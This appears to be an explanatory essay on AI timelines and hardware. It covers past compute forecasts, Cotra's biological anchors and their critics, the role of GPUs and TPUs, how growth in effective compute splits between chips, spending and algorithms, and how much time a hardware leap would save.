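| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: a supercomputer reaches 10<sup>14</sup> | 2004–2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> by October 2005 |
| Bostrom: a supercomputer reaches 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2015–2024 | Japan's Fugaku reached about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> in 2020 |
| Moravec: $1,000 buys 10<sup>14</sup> | 2020s | In 2020, 10<sup>14</sup> cost about $10,000 |
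| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2023 | In 2020, $1,000 bought about 10<sup>13</sup> |

Bostrom's hardware forecast was very good. From 1997 to 2020, the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 15 months, halfway between the two doubling times he had assumed. Kurzweil was much too optimistic, since prices in 2020 were still 2,000 times too high for the machine he predicted for 2023.

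But when Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure for the brain, Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Moravec's company was then building robot vehicles that ran on about 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second, which he reckoned made them about as capable as a guppy. A defender of the prediction could reply that nobody was using Blue Gene/L to build a mind. This is partly fair, because Bostrom had allowed AI researchers up to ten more years to catch up with the hardware.

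The reply works less well for 2020. The most advanced AI of that year, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, which Fugaku at full speed could have done in three days. So a computer beyond Bostrom's upper figure was also powerful enough to train that model, and the result would have been a program that wrote fluent paragraphs but could not be trusted with a long chain of reasoning.

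A single chip can now match some estimates of the brain's speed. Nvidia's H100 accelerator, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, and newer accelerators are faster. But Moravec estimated that the brain's synapses store about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, and storing that much would take 1,250 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Bostrom had expected speed to be the bottleneck because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, but accelerators have far less.

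The date also depends on how much a buyer will pay. In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), AI Impacts asked when enough computing to match the brain would cost no more than a human worker. Paying $100 an hour around the clock for three years comes to $2.6 million. AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing at 1 to 34 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, so matching it at that price would require hardware that provides between 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> and 1.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per second for each dollar. The cheap hardware of 2017 provided between 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>10</sup>, and its price-performance was growing by between 16% and 78% a year.

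These ranges put the crossing point anywhere from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. AI Impacts estimated a 30% chance that the crossing had already happened, a 45% chance that it would happen by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would happen later. Moravec's lower figure for the brain's computing power puts it long in the past. Using that figure, Katja Grace (2015) calculated that running a brain's worth of computation already cost about $3 an hour, and wrote that if hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would have begun.

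### Why matching the brain does not give a date

Moravec expected software to keep up with hardware. He reasoned that AI had stalled from 1960 to 1990 because researchers had only computers that ran about a million instructions per second, roughly the brainpower of an insect. When they got faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognize speech and steer cars. Hanson replied that Moravec had picked fields, such as chess and image analysis, that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Progress in other fields might depend on how much a program knows.

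Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and spend their salaries on computers for the rest. In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have powerful enough machines in year 20, while ten researchers with the whole budget would have them in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error in that time. So even the firmest believer in hardware thought that finding the software would still take many people making many attempts.

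Bostrom correctly predicted the supercomputers but not the learning method that AI would use on them. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to imitate it. He was pessimistic about backpropagation, a method that adjusts a neural network's parameters by tracing its errors backwards, because it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Today's leading systems learn by backpropagation and have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

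A computer that matches the brain's speed can run a mind if someone already has one, but training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998, when he expected factories to train robots on computers a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside them, then copy the results into every robot.

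People have to learn too, so one natural correction is to count all the operations a brain performs while growing up. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in its first 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds. GPT-3's training used a tenth of that. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about twenty times the brain's total, according to an Epoch AI estimate that *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) cites. Neither model was human-level AI. Children evidently learn more from each operation than these models did, or start with more built in.

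Only the part of the old argument about cost still holds. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, the hardware to run a human-level mind cost about $100,000 in 2020, far less than the $2.6 million that AI Impacts would allow. Once somebody has trained such a system, the price of chips may not prevent people from running a great many copies, provided the software is about as efficient as the brain.

### Cotra's biological anchors

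The most ambitious attempt to repair the argument is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. In the report, usually known as Bio Anchors, Cotra asked when AI companies would be able to afford to *train* transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, defines transformative AI in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.

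Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so Cotra used several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. The central ones imagine a neural network about as large as the brain and ask how much practice it would need. The cost of the practice depends on the *horizon*, which here means how long the network must work before it finds out whether an attempt succeeded. In simplified form:

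training FLOP = FLOP per second to run the network × seconds per attempt × number of attempts

Training a network that runs at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second and needs 10<sup>13</sup> attempts takes 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP if each attempt lasts one second, and nearly 10<sup>34</sup> if each lasts a day. A far larger anchor assumes that researchers would have to repeat evolution. It is the total computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived, more than 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP.

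Cotra gave each anchor a weight and compared the result with the effective compute that a company could buy each year. She assumed "business-as-usual" progress in hardware prices, so her forecast already includes steadily cheaper chips but no hardware leap. She also assumed that spending would grow and algorithms would improve. Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors* that she arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

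In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that her assumptions about hardware prices and spending had been close to correct, and that the error came mostly from her assumption about algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. At that rate, a gap that would have taken 20 years to close takes less than 11.

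Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of how much less computing power newer programs needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like that. When John Crox put newer data from Epoch AI into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, the model predicted AGI in 2030.

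Cotra got the hardware about right, but her date for human-level AI still seems to have been around 20 years too late. This is a problem for anyone who wants to predict that date from hardware.

### Can biology tell us anything about the date?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the approach was mistaken, whichever biological number it used. In his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at any given level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the available computing power, but they have no chart of the knowledge and almost no information about how it changes the amount of computing needed.

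Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because we understand it less. He adds that Cotra's median date was about 30 years after she wrote, which fits Platt's Law, an old joke that strong AI is always 30 years away.

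Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) answers that Cotra never assumed AI companies would use the training method whose cost she estimated. If they could afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force in a given year, they would probably have built human-level AI by then, either that way or by a cheaper method. He calls the resulting estimate a "soft upper bound". He also thinks that Platt's Law fits past forecasts only loosely, and that Moravec deserves more credit because his 1988 forecast of 2010–2020 may turn out closer to the truth than the common assumption at the time that human-level AI was far off.

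In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he had heard of the method. One is that it treats computing power as the only serious obstacle, although a company might have the chips and still lack a way for an AI to practise a scientist's work millions of times. He used the method for looser judgments. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, and said he would struggle to understand anyone who put the 2060 figure below 25% or above 75%.

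The upper bound holds only if the brute-force route works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". Models descended from GPT-3 have since gone far beyond that level, which counts against him, but companies did not get there by scaling alone. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* points out that much of the recent speed-up in AI progress came from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and argues that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. Alexander considers it too small to count as a new approach.

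They also disagree about the anchors. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in nematodes, tiny worms. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* treats this as a sign that the method no longer reflected reality, since what happened inside individual worms has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that works for hours or days at a time, hardly changes the forecast.

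If current forecasts are accurate, Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median suggested, but he gave few numbers of his own, so it is harder to say how right he was. An advantage of Cotra's model is that Alexander could find the faulty assumption and measure it, though only afterwards. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now favour.

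If Karnofsky's reading is correct, a hardware leap would make brute force affordable sooner, but it would bring human-level AI sooner only if nobody finds a cheaper way first. People have been finding cheaper ways quickly. At the rate Alexander reports, about every two years better algorithms cut the cost of training as much as a tenfold hardware leap would.

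## How much has better hardware contributed to AI so far?

New hardware has clearly sped up AI progress at least once, when researchers began to train neural networks on chips meant for video games. Other machines, including some designed specifically for AI, made no lasting difference. More recently, AI companies have bought so many chips that it takes some arithmetic to separate the effect of better chips from the effect of more chips.

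### Chips for video games

A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws a scene by doing the same simple calculation for many points at once. This suits neural networks, because running one mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a GPU can calculate many entries of the result at once. A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in an ordinary computer, handles more complicated instructions but only a few at a time.

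*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) compared a desktop computer's CPU with the 240-core graphics card in the same machine. The card trained networks 12 to 72 times as fast, with the biggest gains on the biggest networks. Training a network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. Similar networks in other papers at the time had fewer than 4 million parameters.

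Raina and colleagues had to redesign their software to get this speed. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the time, and moving the numbers on and off the card took the rest. They therefore kept the whole network in the card's memory and sent it training images in large batches. Another kind of network, which needed many small multiplications instead of a few large ones, ran only about ten times faster on the card.

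Three years later, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a network with 60 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in five to six days on two graphics cards. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs got five guesses at what each photograph showed. A version of their network missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to spend training it. They expected faster graphics cards and bigger datasets to improve the results without any new ideas.

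Hardware was only part of this success. Collections with millions of labelled photographs had only recently become available, and the network used a new method to avoid memorizing them. A simpler formula for its artificial neurons also sped up training. In a test, a smaller network using that formula reached the same accuracy in a sixth of the steps, a saving not far short of the tenfold gain that some networks got from a GPU.

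If CPUs had kept doubling in speed every two years, they would have become ten times faster in about seven years and 70 times faster in about 12. Those times are rough upper limits on how much time GPUs saved, because anyone with enough money could use many CPUs instead. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections in three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that another group solved the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs. GPUs therefore saved the most time for researchers who did not have access to a thousand machines.

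### A chip designed for neural networks

Google began considering special chips for its data centres in 2006, but the few programs that could have used them already ran on spare machines at almost no cost. In 2013 the company calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its speech-recognition networks would need so much computing that it would have to double its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first TPU, the chip Google built to avoid this. The company designed, tested and installed it in 15 months.

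The chip contains 65,536 small units that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The numbers have only 8 bits, which is usually precise enough for running a trained network. Multiplying them takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. The engineers also left out most of the circuits that let a CPU or GPU run many kinds of program, so control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

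On six programs that represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference, the TPU was on average about 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPU and CPU that Google was using at the time, and it did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Jouppi and colleagues were Google employees measuring their own chip, but they used real programs and machines that the company had installed. Memory speed limited the TPU on four of the six programs, and they calculated that giving the TPU the GPU's faster memory would have tripled its speed.

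Google used the first TPU only for inference and bought ordinary GPUs for training, so the chip could not have led to new kinds of AI sooner by making training cheaper. It let the company offer products based on networks it already had without paying for twice as many data centres. The project was quick partly because the chip was made of ordinary silicon, plugged into existing servers and ran programs that Google's staff had written with their usual software.

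### Machines that did not last

In the 1980s most AI researchers wrote programs that reasoned with explicit facts and rules, often in a language called Lisp. Lisp machines were computers with circuits designed for that language, but by the late 1980s ordinary workstations could run it about as well for less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982. Over ten years, engineers built computers with many processors for logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine searches for conclusions. The machines worked, but general-purpose processors were improving quickly, and handwritten rules covered too little of the knowledge an intelligent program needs.

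The Connection Machine, which the American company Thinking Machines introduced in 1985, had thousands of small processors working at once, somewhat like a GPU. Hooker groups it with the machines for Lisp and logic programming and considers it poorly suited to neural networks. Moravec's disappointing experience with one suggests a more general problem, the slow communication between its processors. Thinking Machines went bankrupt after funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, dried up.

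All three had to compete with CPUs that got much faster every couple of years. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and by then the next general-purpose chip might have caught up. GPUs avoided this problem because video game players were already paying for their development. Even the neural network chips of around 1990 were short-lived, since each revision required new custom silicon and there were too few customers to pay for it.

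### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation in the 1960s and reinvented it twice, and by 1989 they had combined it with the type of network that later won the ImageNet contest. Yet deep neural networks were not widely accepted until the 2010s. She attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which spend a lot of time moving numbers through a single channel to memory.

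She thinks the lottery continues today. Capsule networks, a design meant to help computers recognize objects from different angles, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which are best at large matrix multiplications. A researcher who tries such a design has to accept slow experiments or write a lot of special software. As chips get better at running today's networks, it becomes harder for other designs to compete.

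The GPU case fits Hooker's argument well. The ideas had existed for decades and succeeded soon after suitable hardware became cheap. But Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation project show that suitable hardware is not enough, since rule-based AI had computers built for it and still lost to other approaches. This is consistent with her argument, because she treats hardware as one of several conditions an idea needs to succeed.

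Google designed the TPU for neural networks because they were already so useful. Available chips influence which ideas succeed, but companies also choose which chips to build based on which ideas have already succeeded. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so her argument is more useful for explaining the past than for identifying which neglected idea deserves a new chip.

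### Buying more chips and buying better ones

Individual cases cannot tell us how much of AI's overall growth came from hardware. For that, researchers split the growth of effective compute into factors. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, estimate three:

1.5 (price-performance) × 2.5 (spending) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25 times a year

They round this down to tenfold a year because every factor is uncertain. Since the factors multiply, counting the doublings from each is a fair way to compare them.

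| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of hardware | 1.5× | 0.58 | 17% |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5× | 1.32 | 38% |
| Algorithms | 3× | 1.58 | 45% |
| Effective compute | 11.25× | 3.49 | 100% |

On these figures, better hardware has contributed less than either spending or algorithms. It accounts for about 31% of the growth in physical compute, and spending accounts for the other 69%.

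Other data give similar results. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Each dollar must have bought about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before.

Epoch AI also estimates the sales and prices of 24 AI chips. Its quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion of spending in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Over those two years, the computing speed that an average dollar bought rose 2.35-fold. Buyers in 2025 therefore got nearly 12 times as much computing speed as buyers in 2023, mostly because they spent five times as much.

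A company can also get more compute from a chip by using it for longer. Epoch AI found that in large training runs since 2018, the speed of each chip had grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold.

| What grew | Growth per year | Share from better chips | Share from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute (Genewein and colleagues) | 3.75× | 31% | 69% (spending) |
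| Training compute of leading language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5× | 22% | 78% (spending) |
| Computing speed of AI chips sold, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 3.4× | 35% | 65% (spending) |
| Compute of large training runs since 2018 (Epoch AI) | 4.2× | 27% | 40% (more chips), 33% (longer runs) |

Better chips supplied between about a fifth and a third of the growth in physical compute, depending on what is counted. Longer training runs will soon stop contributing to that growth. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the leading companies to reach that limit around 2027.

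The last row of the table measures the speed of each chip, while the others measure speed per dollar, and the two can differ a lot. Nvidia's GB300 accelerator is about 200 times as fast as its P100 from 2016, but it costs 5.5 times as much. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times the speed, an improvement of roughly 1.5-fold a year over nine years.

The share of growth in computing power that comes from better chips rather than more chips varies by quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Nearly three-quarters of that increase came from shipping more chips, and the rest came from a newer TPU model.

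### What the price-performance figure leaves out

Price-performance has risen unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36–66%. It grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Anyone measuring the trend in early 2024 would have concluded that better hardware was contributing almost nothing.

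Price also depends on who is buying. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays only what it costs to have the chip made, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. That part of the advantage would disappear for outside buyers if Google charged them a similar margin.

The figures use each chip's maximum speed, which real programs rarely reach. They also leave out an important source of speed, the use of shorter numbers. To compare chips fairly, Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Yet if a network works just as well with the shorter numbers, as Google's did on the first TPU, its users get twice the speed. Engineers have to design circuits for short numbers and researchers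 have to find ways to train or run networks with them, so it is hard to say whether this gain belongs to hardware or software.

Prices for using trained models have fallen faster than chip prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. If better hardware cut prices 1.5-fold a year, it would account for 18% to 25% of that fall. The rest came from more efficient models and from competition between the companies that sell access to them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

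### How researchers measure better algorithms

Researchers can measure hardware progress using chips' prices and published speeds. Algorithms have no comparable figures, so researchers estimate how much compute a new method saves. A method that reaches the same score as an older one with a tenth of the compute has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 10.

Companies rarely train the same model with both old and new methods, so researchers have to compare different models. Anson Ho describes two ways to do this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). One is to find models that reached the same level of ability in different years and measure how quickly the compute they needed fell. The other is to fit a statistical formula that relates ability to compute and date across many models.

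The first method can give very inaccurate estimates when there are few models to compare. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI probably already had better methods than xAI, but treating the difference as one month of progress would imply that algorithms improve by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million, in a year.

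The statistical method has a related weakness. Ho and colleagues used it in 2024 to estimate that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times better each year. They assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. Ho now considers that clearly false, and reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

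Later estimates for algorithms range from 3-fold to about 20-fold a year, and most barely count improvements in the training that follows a model's first large run. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Lifland's earlier comparison, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, put the rate at about 6.3-fold. The uncertainty greatly affects the total but has less effect on hardware's place in it. The table uses Genewein and colleagues' estimates for hardware and spending and varies only the estimate for algorithms.

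| If algorithms improve each year by | Effective compute grows by | Share from better hardware | Share from spending | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7.5× | 20% | 45% | 34% |
| 3× | 11× | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| 10× | 38× | 11% | 25% | 64% |
| 50× | 188× | 8% | 18% | 75% |

(The shares are rounded, so some rows do not add up to exactly 100%.)

### Gains that appear only at large scale

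All of these calculations treat algorithms as a separate factor that saves the same proportion of compute in small models as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the improvements in a small modern language model with older methods, one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most improvements had saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the change to the modern type of network, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even after adding generous estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested, the total gain was below 100, far short of 22,000.

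Most of the missing gain seems to come from a change in network design. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. Nearly all now use the Transformer, which can process many words at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute.

The reason is a difference in how quickly each design improves. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, and the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as a power of compute. If this part is proportional to C<sup>−a</sup> for the LSTM and C<sup>−b</sup> for the Transformer, where C is compute, then the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is

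gain = k × C<sup>1 − a/b</sup>

where k is a constant. If a and b were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. Because b is larger, the gain rises with compute.

If the exponent 1 − a/b is 0.35, which roughly fits their results, each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain 2.2 times as large. If companies use about four times as much compute every year, the gain grows by more than 60% a year, even if nobody invents anything after the Transformer. An analyst who compares each year's models with an LSTM will see steady algorithmic progress, but will see none if they use an earlier Transformer as the baseline. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the same mistake, in which an analyst attributes the growing benefit of one old invention to a stream of new ones.

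At the scale of 2023 models, about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over 2012. The change from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better division of compute between network size and training data, whose benefit also depends on scale, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes supplied 88% of the gain, measured in doublings.

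These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of the estimate. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. That would be the kind of lottery Hooker describes. But the experiments count operations rather than hours, so the Transformer's advantage in them cannot simply come from running faster on GPUs.

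Data may matter more than either design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined each year's training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12 and newer methods only 3.7. Patel and Han warn against concluding that the methods were unimportant, because many of them were designed to keep very large training runs from failing. Such methods save little compute in a small model, but without them a company could not have made good use of its extra chips.

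### Dividing the credit again

When model size stays fixed, hardware and algorithms have improved at about the same pace. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) examines a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. It estimates that better algorithms cut the operations needed by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026, which is close to the 1.5-fold yearly gain in hardware price-performance.

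The same work looks at the cost of repeating an old result. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost up to about $50,000 to train in 2019, and in 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched it for $672. The 74-fold saving breaks down roughly as follows:

10 (cheaper hardware) × 3 (fewer operations, mainly through better data) × 2.5 (everything else, such as keeping the chips busier) ≈ 74

Hardware supplied just over half of the doublings here. The estimate is rough, since OpenAI never published all the details of GPT-2's training, and the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of four. But it makes sense that hardware's share was larger than in the earlier tables, because Karpathy was repeating a fixed task and had no reason to spend more than OpenAI had, and because methods that work best at scale help little with a model that small.

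Some algorithmic gains depend on using more compute, and crediting these partly to hardware raises its share more modestly for the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues find that algorithms improved 2.1-fold a year for companies that kept increasing their compute. For someone who stayed at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, they would have improved only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.3-fold a year. The remaining factor of 1.6 a year came from using the algorithms with more compute. We can split that factor between hardware and spending according to their shares of physical compute, 31% and 69%.

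| | Better hardware | Spending | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the whole 2.1-fold gain as algorithms | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| Crediting the scale-dependent part to compute | 27% | 60% | 13% |

The second row probably understates how much algorithms contributed. It leaves out most improvements in data and all the recent progress in reinforcement learning. The extra compute would also have achieved far less without the Transformer, and there is no single correct way to divide a gain that needed both. But in both rows, spending more on hardware contributed about twice as much to companies' progress as better hardware did.

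## How much time would a leap in hardware save?

At the recent pace of AI progress, hardware that suddenly offered ten times as much computing per dollar would bring human-level AI forward by about a year. The saving is small because increased spending and better algorithms would soon have provided most of that gain anyway.

### The basic calculation

Suppose human-level AI needs D orders of magnitude more effective compute than companies have today, and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year. The wait is then D/g years. A leap that multiplies price-performance by h supplies log<sub>10</sub>(h) of the missing orders of magnitude at once, which shortens the wait to (D − log<sub>10</sub>(h))/g. The difference between the two waits is

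time saved = log<sub>10</sub>(h) / g

Genewein and colleagues put growth at about tenfold a year, which makes g equal to 1. A tenfold leap then saves one year, a 100-fold leap two and a 1,000-fold leap three. At their rate of 1.5-fold a year, ordinary chips take 5.7 years to become ten times better value. A tenfold leap would give companies almost six years of hardware progress at once, but bring human-level AI one year sooner.

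The saving is larger when other progress is slower.

| What keeps growing | Growth in effective compute per year | Saved by a 10-fold leap | Saved by a 100-fold leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms, with algorithms improving 10-fold | 38× | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Hardware, spending and algorithms, with algorithms improving 3-fold | About 10× | 1 year | 2 years |
| Hardware and algorithms (3-fold), with spending flat | 4.5× | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
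| Hardware alone | 1.5× | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

However good the device is, it can't save more than the time between its arrival and the date when human-level AI would have come without it.

The time saved depends on how much better a new device is than the chips on sale when it arrives. Suppose engineers promise a device 100 times better than today's chips, and it takes six years to reach the market. Ordinary chips will have improved 11-fold by then, so the device will be only about nine times better and will save 11 months instead of two years.

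The formula also assumes that a leap leaves other progress unchanged. If companies responded to cheaper chips by spending less, the leap would save less time than the formula predicts. But they might spend more, because each dollar would achieve more, and their researchers could run extra experiments that led to better algorithms. The leap would then save more time than predicted.

### When only part of the work gets faster

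A new device rarely speeds up everything a computer has to do. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a device does 90 hours of that work 100 times faster. That part takes 0.9 hours, but the other ten hours remain, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours, which is only 9.2 times faster.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, is the general rule:

overall gain = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

where p is the share of the original time that the device affects and s is how much faster it does that part. Here are the results for a device that is 100 times faster.

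| Share of the work affected | Overall gain | Time saved at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 0.3 years |
| 90% | 9.2× | 0.96 years |
| 99% | 50× | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 100× | 2 years |

If the device affects 90% of the work, making it infinitely fast would raise the gain only from 9.2 to 10. Engineers would do better to find ways to use the device for more of the work.

The same arithmetic applies to costs. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) points out that a large cluster needs cooling, power equipment, fast connections between chips, and staff, as well as chips. If chips made up 60% of the total cost and became free, a given budget would buy only 2.5 times as much computing, which would save less than five months at tenfold annual growth. A device that also used much less electricity and cooling would save more time.

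Some steps in training have to follow one another, so companies can't speed them up by adding more chips. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that the time needed to move data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. At that scale, a device that calculated faster but moved data no faster might save very little time.

### Why a leap matters more to someone who expects 2050

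The time saved depends on how much compute human-level AI requires in total, because spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for decades. D is missing from the formula only because the formula assumes constant growth. In his 2023 takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated that the effective compute of the largest training run would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, not counting any help from AI. He expected that to fall to 0.4 once companies could no longer devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single run.

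In a hypothetical case, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude (tenfold) a year from the start of 2027 to the start of 2032, then by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. A device with 100 times the price-performance of its rivals arrives just as growth slows, and companies can use it immediately.

| Orders of magnitude still needed in 2027 | Date without the device | Date with the device | Time saved |
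|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Start of 2029 | Start of 2029 | None |
| 5.4 | Start of 2033 | Start of 2032 | 1 year |
| 7 | Start of 2037 | Start of 2032 | 5 years |
| 12 | Mid-2049 | Mid-2044 | 5 years |

The device therefore shouldn't change the forecast of someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, but someone who expects it around 2050 should move that date five years earlier. A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute human-level AI requires can't know how much time the device would save. If each row is equally likely, the average saving is 2.75 years, but no row has a saving close to that.

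Davidson's own results show a similar pattern. In his model, AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks would take 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and AI that could do all of them would take 10<sup>36</sup>. As AI takes over research tasks, both chips and algorithms improve faster. He compared his dates with those from Cotra's method, which doesn't include this feedback.

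| FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>33</sup> | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10<sup>36</sup> | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10<sup>39</sup> | 2062 | 2050 |

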